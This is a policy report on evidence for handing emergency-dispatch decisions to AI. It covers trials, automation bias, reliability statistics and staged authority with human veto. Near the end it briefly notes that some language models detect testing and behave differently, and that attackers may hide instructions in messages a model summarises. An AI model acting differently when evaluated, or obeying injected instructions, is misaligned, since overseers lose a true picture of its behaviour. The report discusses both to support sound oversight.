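Alerts may still improve recognition, because the trial's counts are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The researchers chose the trial's size to detect an improvement of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. Their rate was this high partly because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise.

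Downtime is also a concern. The model processed only three-quarters of the calls the service received, so if it had held decision authority, dispatchers would have needed a fallback procedure for the rest.

### Choosing who gets the first ambulance in Sweden

In the MADLAD trial, dispatchers had to choose which of several waiting patients would get the next free ambulance, much as in the two-caller example. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in two Swedish dispatch centres from February 2021 to December 2024. A model calculated a risk score for each patient from details such as age and type of call, and from the answers and notes that nurses had entered. When a dispatcher pressed a button to compare the waiting patients, the software randomly either marked the one at highest risk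 or hid the result. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and chose a patient.

The trial covered 1,245 such shortages, involving 2,764 adults whom nurses had already judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. The researchers compared how sick the patients had been using the National Early Warning Score, a standard measure calculated from vital signs such as pulse and breathing. Ambulance crews usually recorded these signs on arrival. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied.

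| How the first ambulance was assigned | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the risk marking | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the risk marking | 68.3% |
| Always to the patient the model ranked highest (estimated) | 72.2% |

The trial's main result was the difference between dispatchers with and without the marking, an odds ratio of 1.28 (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, *p* = 0.047). Dispatchers beat chance by about 7 percentage points without the marking and by nearly 13 with it. With the marking, they also sent the ambulance sooner after making the comparison, at a median of 96 seconds instead of 202, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

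This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 shortages because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They warn that whether the result is statistically significant could depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's process for filling in missing vital signs. The groups were also uneven, with 660 shortages with the marking and 585 without it. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the software hid its answer, which would suggest that they wanted the advice.

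A monitoring committee identified no incidents or patient safety issues. This offers some reassurance about using the tool for lower-priority patients, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare, serious harm. The trial also cannot show that the tool would be safe for patients who need a lights-and-sirens response, because none took part.

Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the model's highest-risk patient in 80.9 percent of shortages when they could see the model's marking and 54.0 percent when they could not, so the advice changed many of their choices. If they had always followed it, an estimated 72.2 percent of their choices would have been correct. This implies that, in the fifth of cases where they overrode the model, its choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

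That estimate is more credible than most claims about what would have happened otherwise, because crews measured the vital signs of nearly all the patients, regardless of who got the first ambulance. But a patient's condition can change during the wait, and vital signs do not capture every good reason for sending an ambulance, so some overrides that count as errors may have been sensible.

### AI triage in three American emergency departments

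A larger study, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, compared care at three emergency departments in one US health system before and after they introduced AI triage software. The software predicts whether a patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It then recommends an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and explains the recommendation in plain language. The nurse still assigns the level and may disagree with the recommendation.

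*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic follow-up to the study, compares the 180 days before each site introduced the software with the 180 days after. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, so more patients could use fast-track care. The share in the middle level fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The number in the two most urgent levels hardly changed, at about 22,700 in each period. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software. The departments also handled 9.6 percent more visits.

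Nurses' agreement mattered because the software could not assign a level itself. If it recommended level 4 for a patient whom the nurse would have put in level 3, the patient reached fast-track care only if the nurse accepted the change. But comparing visits where nurses agreed with visits where they disagreed is a poor way to measure the software's benefit, because nurses probably agree more readily about straightforward patients, who would move through the department faster anyway. Randomly hiding some recommendations, as the Swedish researchers did, avoids this problem.

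The before-and-after design leaves other explanations open. Two consecutive half-years cover different seasons, and the departments introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing the demand for care. Shorter stays do not show that patients in the less urgent levels could safely wait. An agency would also want under-triage figures, preferably from researchers with no commercial interest. The follow-up's corresponding author, Scott Levin, works for the diagnostics company Danaher.

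### How much a human check catches

Agencies often justify giving an AI more authority by pointing out that a person can still stop it. The protection this gives depends on how often the person notices a wrong decision. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides figures for a rough calculation.

In one study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers, who averaged five months of practice with mammograms, gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

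Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5 percent) are wrong. If inexperienced readers erred on those 50 at their usual rate of about 20 percent, they would let 10 through, or 1 percent of all recommendations. At the 80 percent error rate they had when the advice was wrong, they would let 40 through, or 4 percent.

| Readers | Errors when advice was right | Errors when advice was wrong | Let through at the lower rate, out of 50 | Let through at the higher rate, out of 50 |
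|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 10 | 40 |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 9 | 38 |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 9 | 27 |

A manager who expected the check to remove four-fifths of the AI's errors would find that it removed only one-fifth. But the "usual" 20 percent is the readers' error rate when the AI was right. The experiment had no unaided group, as Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes, and readers working alone might have erred more than 20 percent of the time. If so, the calculation overstates the effect of bad advice. The AI was also simulated and, according to Sánchez, was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use.

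The eye-tracking experiment did have an unaided comparison. Its readers missed 29 percent of the relevant cancers when working alone and 61 percent when the AI had failed to flag them. If an AI missed 5 percent of cases, readers with those miss rates would let through about 1.5 percent of all cases without automation bias and 3 percent with it. Automation bias would therefore double the number of errors that get through, a smaller increase than in the first calculation.

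Checking can also introduce errors, because a person may reverse a correct recommendation. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the person fails to correct, and *s* the share of right ones that the person reverses. The final error rate is *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *s*. If all errors are equally bad, the check helps only when *e* × (1 − *m*) is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*.

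If an AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, it makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations. A nurse who misses 80 percent of them catches 10, so her review adds more errors than it removes if she also reverses more than 10 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 1 in 95. If she misses only 20 percent, she catches 40, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 24. Even above these thresholds, a veto can still be worthwhile if the mistakes it catches, such as leaving a stroke patient at the back of the queue, are much worse than the ones it introduces.

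### Measuring the check before relying on it

An agency should measure *m* and *s* for its own staff, at realistic workloads and within the time available for cancelling an order. It can plant errors, including wrong recommendations and missing alerts, in simulated shifts, since doing this on live calls would endanger patients. The planted errors should be about as rare as the AI's real ones, because staff who see a mistake every few minutes will probably be more watchful than they would be at work. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes work by researchers who argue for testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because an average result can hide what happens when the AI fails.

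Safeguards need testing too. Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The Swedish trial did this with a red marking for high confidence and an orange one for low confidence. The model's choice was correct in 78.5 percent of the high-confidence cases and 67.4 percent of the low-confidence ones, so the colours were informative. But dispatchers followed the advice almost equally often in both groups, at 81.7 and 80.3 percent.

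### Why an advisory record is not independent evidence

Even a long record as an advisor reflects what staff and the AI achieved together, so it can overstate how safe the AI would be making binding decisions. Suppose nurses accepted 950 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations and few of those patients came to harm. If the 50 they rejected were the worst, that record would make the AI look safer than it was, because an AI making binding decisions would put all 1,000 into effect.

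Agreement between staff and the AI is also weak confirmation when each can influence the other. In Sweden, dispatchers agreed with the model far more often when they could see its choice. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians can influence the AI too. In a sample of cases where the AI went first, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses only 3 percent of the time. When the clinician went first, it included all three 48 percent of the time. An auditor who saw only the high rate of agreement might conclude that the clinician and the AI had reached the same answer independently.

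Silent running hides the model's output so that it can't influence the nurse, but the model's data can still reflect her judgment. The Swedish model, like the one at Mount Sinai, used notes that nurses had typed, so a nurse's suspicions could affect its ranking.

Agencies can make an advisory record more useful by hiding the AI's output in a random sample of cases. In another sample, they can record the nurse's first choice before she sees the output. The log should list her first choice, the AI's recommendation and the final decision separately, so that reviewers can see when advice changed a decision and whether the change was an improvement.

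### From ignored advice to a trial of promotion

If staff ignore good advice from an AI, that is an argument for making its decisions binding. Dispatchers in Copenhagen would have recognised more cardiac arrests if they had acted on every alert, and staff in Sweden would probably have sent more ambulances to the sickest patient first if they had always followed the AI's advice. But both estimates assume that everything else would stay the same once the AI had authority, and it might not.

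In Copenhagen, the model failed to flag 15 percent of cardiac arrests. If dispatchers came to see arrests as the software's job, they might recognise fewer of the ones it missed, and they could lose skill over time. Sending a full response to every flagged call would occupy ambulances that other patients need. In Sweden, dispatchers left out shortages in which distance or danger at the scene affected the choice. A promoted system would need another way to identify those cases. Nurses might also write their notes differently if they knew the software would act on them.

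Only a trial that lets the AI decide by default can test these effects. An agency could randomly assign shifts to the current arrangement or to one in which the AI sends the ambulance unless the nurse cancels. It should also consider a third group in which the AI still only advises but its advice is better designed, because fewer false alerts or clearer reasons might bring much of the benefit without letting the AI decide.

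The Swedish results suggest first trying a limited version, in which the model decides only when its confidence is high and dispatchers decide the rest. The model was designed to have high confidence in about half of cases. Spangler and colleagues estimated that this version would have sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in 71.8 percent of shortages, almost the same as the 72.2 percent estimated for following the model every time.

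## How many cases are enough, and what a record cannot show

In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers saw the model's advice in 660 shortages, and the monitoring committee identified no safety incidents. Even if none occurred, 660 cases are too few to rule out one serious failure in every 300 cases. An agency that wants to give an AI more authority has to decide how rare serious failures must be, and then work out how many cases it would take to show that.

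### Counting failure-free cases

Suppose an AI fails in a share *p* of its decisions, and one failure makes the next no more likely. Its chance of getting through one decision without failing is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual test requires enough cases that an AI with failure rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

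*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of this fraction is about −3. When *p* is small, the bottom is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time to collect the clean cases at 50 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 20 months |

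At one evacuation order every three years, a county would need about 9,000 years to collect 2,995 cases.

An AI with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, but this does not mean that an AI that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

If the AI fails even once in 2,995 cases, the agency can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 again, it needs about 4,740 cases in all, with no second failure. Even an AI that averages one failure in 3,000 decisions, a third of the allowed rate, has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 cases.

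The agency should therefore decide before the test how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 2,995 cases and extends the test to 4,740 only when a failure appears, it gives the AI a second chance to pass. An AI that fails once in 1,000 decisions would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The count should include only cases in which the failure could have happened. If one call in ten is an emergency, 2,995 calls contain about 300 emergencies. If an AI misses none of them, this shows that its miss rate is below 1 in 100, but not that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The log also has to separate missed emergencies from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a self-driving car's safety monitor should step in. They found that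 records listing failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to be cautious.

No formula can determine how small *p* should be. An AI that makes 50,000 decisions a year and fails in 1 of every 1,000 will fail about 50 times a year, which may be unacceptable if each failure could kill someone and trivial if each delays a driver by ten minutes. The human error rate can serve as a baseline. If nurses make the same kind of mistake once in 200 decisions, the agency needs only 598 cases without that mistake to show that the AI makes it less often.

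### Why decisions in one disaster count for less

The formula treats each case as a new test, but decisions made during one disaster often rely on the same information. In a flood, an AI might decide 200 times where to send drinking water, using the same river forecast, road map and list of open shelters. If the map still shows a bridge that the river has washed away, many of those decisions will be wrong for the same reason. The 200th good decision made with a correct map adds little to what the agency learned from the first few.

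Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions in each event, and *ρ* is the correlation between failures within an event. The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if all the decisions in an event succeed or fail together.

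With 200 decisions per event and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions in the same event, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. An agency with 3,000 decisions from 15 floods therefore has about as much information as 3,000 / 10.95 = 274 independent decisions would provide. If all 3,000 went well, the agency can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 90, rather than the 1 in 1,000 it would get by applying the simple formula to all 3,000.

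Collecting more decisions from each flood would hardly help, because the decisions from one flood, however many there are, cannot provide more information than 1/*ρ* independent decisions, which is 20 in this example. Fifteen floods could therefore never provide more information than 300 independent decisions. To match 2,995 independent cases, the agency would need about 164 floods with 200 decisions each.

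These figures are approximate, because statisticians developed the design effect for estimating averages and it is less exact for rare failures. The agency also has to assume a value for *ρ*, because a record with no failures cannot show whether failures cluster. It could get a rough value from smaller errors, such as late deliveries, and check how much the answer changes with other values. The most cautious choice is to count each flood as a single case. Fifteen floods without a failure would then be consistent with the AI failing in as many as 18 percent of floods.

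Everyday calls cluster too, though probably less. A software fault may affect every call on one shift, and an icy morning may bring a hundred falls that the software handles the same way. An agency should report how many separate days and events its record covers, along with the number of decisions.

Doubts about independence can make a longer clean record less convincing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show how this can happen when an assessor thinks a system is probably good but suspects that the test results are linked. For example, the cases may all have been easy, or the people checking the results may have missed failures. At first, each clean case raises the assessor's confidence. But a good but imperfect system should fail eventually, so after enough clean cases, easy tests or poor checking become the more likely explanation.

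The point at which this happens depends on how strong the assessor's initial doubts were. An agency can reduce these doubts by hiding some known errors among the cases its reviewers check. If the reviewers miss half of the hidden errors, a clean record is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Proving very high reliability

Engineers have studied the limits of such records for decades, mostly for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run without failure for some period, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same period again before failing. They also discussed a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The observer would have to watch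 a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

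Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They estimated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for disaster logistics. Testing takes less time if a system makes decisions slowly but engineers can test it quickly. A system that takes one input a day would need about 16 months of testing to reach the same standard if each test took a tenth of a second. An AI that chooses each morning which depots to restock could work through thousands of simulated mornings in a day. But someone still has to judge whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the software.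 Judging the answers could be the harder part in logistics, because an agency may never learn which town needed the water most.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

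Estimating a failure rate takes far more cases than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate of its self-driving cars to within 20 percent. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. By the same arithmetic, an agency whose AI fails once in 1,000 decisions would need about 96,000 decisions to estimate its failure rate that precisely.

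Companies began carrying passengers before they had such proof. Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem that developers face. Only large-scale use can settle how safe the cars are, but the uncertainty is a reason to avoid large-scale use. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and feedback after deployment.

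Most emergency decisions do not need to be as reliable as an airliner. In exercises, people using the triage method START gave about a quarter of casualties the wrong tag, so an agency could learn a lot about an AI's ordinary triage errors from a few hundred casualties. Rare failures that affect everyone at once, such as the collapse of ambulance dispatch across London in 1992, are much harder to rule out from a record. To show from its record alone that such a collapse would happen less than once a century, a city would need about 300 years without one.

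### Adding other evidence to the record

These numbers are discouraging, but an agency can know more about a system than its record shows. It may have checked the design, run simulations and tested the parts separately. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to count such evidence, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a full description of how likely every possible failure rate is, which few assessors could justify. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*. The calculation then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a clean record and 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the number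 of cases is approximately:

*n* = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose an agency wants to show that an AI fails less than once in 1,000 decisions, and its goal is once in 10,000. If it is already 90 percent confident that the AI meets the goal, it needs about 830 clean cases instead of 2,995. If it is 50 percent confident, it needs about 3,270, and if it is only 10 percent confident, about 5,710. (The 95 percent here is the assessor's degree of belief, so it does not mean quite the same as in the simpler formula.)

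The same method changes RAND's figure of 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10 percent confident would need 476 million. Strong evidence from outside the record can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but an agency whose outside evidence is weak is better off admitting it and collecting more cases.

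Justifying the 90 percent is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90 percent. Few emergency agencies, if any, could name eight comparable AI systems with long enough records to count as successes.

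Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but they expected only a modest gain at the highest levels of reliability. A developer's good reputation supports a weak belief that a system is that reliable, and a feasible amount of testing strengthens the belief only a little. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar position in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

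Design analysis works best on the simple parts of a system. Engineers cannot check every case in which a learned model might rank two callers badly. But they may be able to prove that a separate rule, a few lines long, will always stop the software from leaving a district without an ambulance, as long as the software has accurate ambulance locations. The agency could then rely on the proof to rule out that failure and on the record to assess bad rankings. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop is easier to verify than the software that drives it.

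Simulation can supply far more cases than real life. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven more than 20 million. But a simulator contains only the problems its designers included. If the designers assumed that ambulance crews always report when they are free, a million simulated calls will not show what happens when crews are too busy to report.

The reduction in testing also depends on a clean record. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the assessor wanted to show that cars involved in 43 deaths were still 20 percent safer than human drivers. RAND's method required about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method required about 79 billion, even with 90 percent confidence at the start. An agency that uses prior evidence to shorten a test should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the AI fails.

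### New hazards and new conditions

A record shows how an AI performed under the conditions in which the agency collected it. If those conditions change, the record is still useful, but it may be much less so.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much less a record is worth as evidence when conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has a clean record from autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9 percent of driving in the new season, compared with 14 percent in the old. But 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season replace only about 120 from the new one. Additional old cases help less and less, because they cannot settle whether the seasons are comparable.

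Zhao and colleagues found that the number of miles needed in a new city depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the safety claim there. It needs about 19 million more clean miles in a second city if the assessor is 99 percent confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent confident.

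In both examples, the assessor believes the new conditions are no harder than the old ones, but an agency often faces harder ones. If an AI has directed supplies in ten river floods and a dam then fails, the water will arrive faster, reach other neighbourhoods and perhaps carry chemicals from a flooded factory. Nobody could be very confident that the dam failure is no harder to handle than the earlier floods, so the old record supports almost no claim about the AI's failure rate in the new conditions.

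Research on emergency automation has not filled this gap. In *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, Liu, Chu and Feng (2026) reviewed 198 studies published from 2010 to 2025. They found persistent problems when systems face data that differ from the data they were built on, limited validation of decision algorithms, and little stress-testing under uncertainty.

An agency can list the range of conditions in its record, such as the highest river level, the most calls waiting and the most roads closed at once. These figures are a reasonable starting point for the AI's operating limits, but they are not sufficient, because a river level and a number of waiting calls that have each occurred before can still occur together for the first time.

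### Software updates

After an update, a record may no longer describe the AI that the agency is using. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only if it was done on the same version of the software. A vendor that updates a model to correct one error may introduce others. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can reduce a system's reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

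Agencies may not always notice an update. Jensen and colleagues found that 88 percent of the AI products they identified for emergency management were available as online services, which run on the company's computers. A company could change such a product without anyone at the agency installing anything. If an AI has decision authority, the contract should require the company to keep the same version unless it first notifies the agency and gets its consent to a change.

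After an update, the agency can run the new version on the stored cases and compare its choices with the old version's, instead of starting again. If both versions make the same choice in all 2,995 cases, the old record is good evidence about the new version in similar cases, provided the vendor did not use the stored cases to develop the update. If the versions differ in 40 cases, reviewers can examine those 40. A high rate of disagreement, or even one dangerous new choice, would be a reason to return the AI to silent running.

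This comparison is weaker when decisions affect one another. If the new version sends a different ambulance to the first call, the stored record no longer shows which ambulances would have been free for the second. The agency then has to replay whole shifts in a simulator that tracks the fleet.

Changes outside the AI can also invalidate the record. A new speech recognition program, a revised call form or a different map supplier would change what the AI receives, even if the model stayed the same. The agency should treat these changes as updates and run the same comparison.

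### Lost connections and manipulated inputs

An agency will probably collect most of its record on days when the network works. Jensen and colleagues found that about 78 percent of products need a continuous online connection, 11 percent can tolerate brief interruptions and 10 percent can work fully offline. Most cloud products need the company's own servers to be running as well as a local connection. If those servers fail during a disaster, the agency may struggle to get help, since 68 percent of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical assistance.

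Average availability is a poor guide to this risk. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Those hours may do little harm if they are spread across quiet nights, but a hurricane that cuts power and phone lines could cause all nine in one evening. The agency should therefore ask how the service performed during past disasters and whether its servers are in the same region as the control room.

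A partial loss can be more dangerous than a complete one, because staff know to take over when the screen goes blank. If the software loses its connection to the ambulances but keeps running, it may go on making choices from positions that are twenty minutes old. An AI with decision authority should check the age of its data and stop deciding when the data are too old.

Deliberate manipulation also makes the sample-size formula unreliable, because the formula works only if test cases resemble the cases the AI will meet in use, including how often difficult ones occur. Attackers seek out those difficult cases. If an AI fails on one input in 10,000, an ordinary caller will rarely produce it, but an attacker who finds it can send it a hundred times in an hour. Attackers could also submit false damage reports to draw crews away from a neighbourhood, or hide instructions to a language model in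 a message it is supposed to summarise.

Even callers who mean no harm will say "chest pain" more often if they learn that it brings an ambulance sooner. The AI's earlier record would then overstate how well it can tell urgent calls from others. A clean record therefore cannot replace a security test by people who are trying to make the AI fail.

Some general-purpose language models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in an obvious exercise may therefore not carry over to real calls, so an agency should compare it with the model's behaviour during silent running.

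### Exercises and deliberate faults

Exercises let an agency test conditions that are missing from its record. It can simulate a dam failure with three times the usual number of calls and half the roads closed, and watch how the AI and the staff respond. In fault injection, testers also break parts of the system on purpose. They might cut the network, freeze the reported ambulance positions, delay the river gauge readings by an hour or give two shelters the same address.

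An exercise could have exposed the London Ambulance Service's problems under full load, and its faulty backup server, without putting a patient at risk. For each fault, the agency should record whether the AI detected it, whether it stopped making decisions, how long staff took to start the fallback procedure and how many calls went wrong in the meantime.

Fault injection can also reduce the number of cases needed to study a rare problem. Suppose stale ambulance positions affect 1 in 100 decisions, and the agency wants to show that they cause a failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions overall. Showing this from the record would take 29,956 ordinary decisions. The agency can instead create the fault in every test. If the AI handles 299 such cases without failing, its failure rate with stale positions is below 1 in 100. Since stale positions affect only 1 in 100 decisions, they cause a failure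 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions overall.

This reduction in tests depends on knowing how often the fault occurs. If stale positions affect 1 in 10 decisions during a storm, the same 299 tests show only that stale positions cause a failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 storm decisions. The tests also have to cover many different scenarios. If they all use the same simulated storm, they will share its peculiarities, just as 200 decisions in a real flood share one map.

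Exercises are better for finding failures than for estimating how often they will happen, because the organisers choose the conditions. If an AI fails 5 of 20 deliberately difficult exercises, that does not mean it will fail 25 percent of the time in ordinary use. An AI that passes all 20 may still fail in a situation nobody thought to include, since organisers tend to test the problems they already know about. An agency can partly correct for this by having outsiders, such as a neighbouring control room or a security team, choose some of the faults and keep them secret from the vendor and the staff on shift.

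## Handing over authority in stages and taking it back

An agency can widen an AI's authority in stages instead of choosing between advice and full control. Medicine has begun to do this, but without agreed rules. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for sepsis-detection software and said that nobody knows. The stages below are therefore a proposal.

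### Four stages

The table uses the example of software that chooses which low-priority call gets the next free ambulance. The agency has to fill in the numbers before each stage begins.

| Stage | What happens to an order | Evidence needed to enter | Finding that sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | No ambulance moves until the nurse agrees | In silent running, the AI did at least as well as staff, overall and for each group of callers; it coped with full load and faulty data | Staff decide worse with the advice than without it, or have no time to review it |
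| Timed veto | The ambulance goes unless the nurse cancels within, say, 20 seconds | Nurses caught a set share of planted errors at peak load; a trial on randomly chosen shifts then found results no worse than before | A serious error gets past the nurse, or the share of planted errors caught drops below the set level |
| Review after the fact | The ambulance goes at once, and a clinician reads every case within a day | Cancellations did no more good than harm; no serious failure in a number of cases fixed beforehand | A serious error that a nurse could have stopped, or an error rate above the limit |
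| Sampled audit | The ambulance goes at once, and a clinician reads a random sample, plus every death, complaint and repeat call | Full review has established the normal error rate, and reviewers find most planted errors | Errors in the sample reach the alarm level, or a complaint exposes a serious fault that the audit missed |

The AI gains decision authority at the timed veto. A draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on 24 November 2026 makes the same distinction for clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. A chance to stop the output does not count, nor does a later check, reviewing only a sample of outputs, or approval by a clinician with too little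 time to judge.

A veto is weak protection, and the main reason to have one is that reviewing the cancellations shows whether staff are catching mistakes or adding them. Suppose nurses cancel 30 orders in a month. If blinded reviewers find that 25 of those orders were mistakes, the veto is useful and should stay, but if they find that 25 were sound, the nurses are mostly adding errors.

Some decisions should skip the veto stage because nobody could veto them in time. An earthquake alert that opens fire station doors would go from silent running to review after the fact, and the agency would need stronger evidence from replays to make up for the missing stage. Many other decisions should never reach the last stage. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical software, assigned to each task separately, and treats greater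 autonomy as optional. It also proposes that hospitals downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that supported it fail.

Another medical framework, *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, reserves for physicians the tasks with time-critical or possibly irreversible consequences. That makes sense in a clinic where a physician is available, but in a control room with forty calls waiting, lack of time is the main argument for handing a decision to an AI. Applied there, the rule would exclude much of what emergency agencies want AI to do, including the cases where it might help most.

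### Utah's prescription pilots

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne creams to adults who have not seen a doctor. The AI chooses from a fixed set of treatments, using photographs of the face and a questionnaire. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample in the last. The company's post, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*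 (2026), describes two physicians approving each early prescription, reviews at least weekly in the middle stage, and a 10 percent sample each month in the last.

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The early stages must also last at least four and eight weeks. These are sensible features for an emergency agency to copy, especially the written approval. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would instead automatically give a company a provisional two-year licence for its clinical AI if the state failed to decide within 90 days. Under such a rule, an AI could gain authority because an overworked agency missed the deadline.

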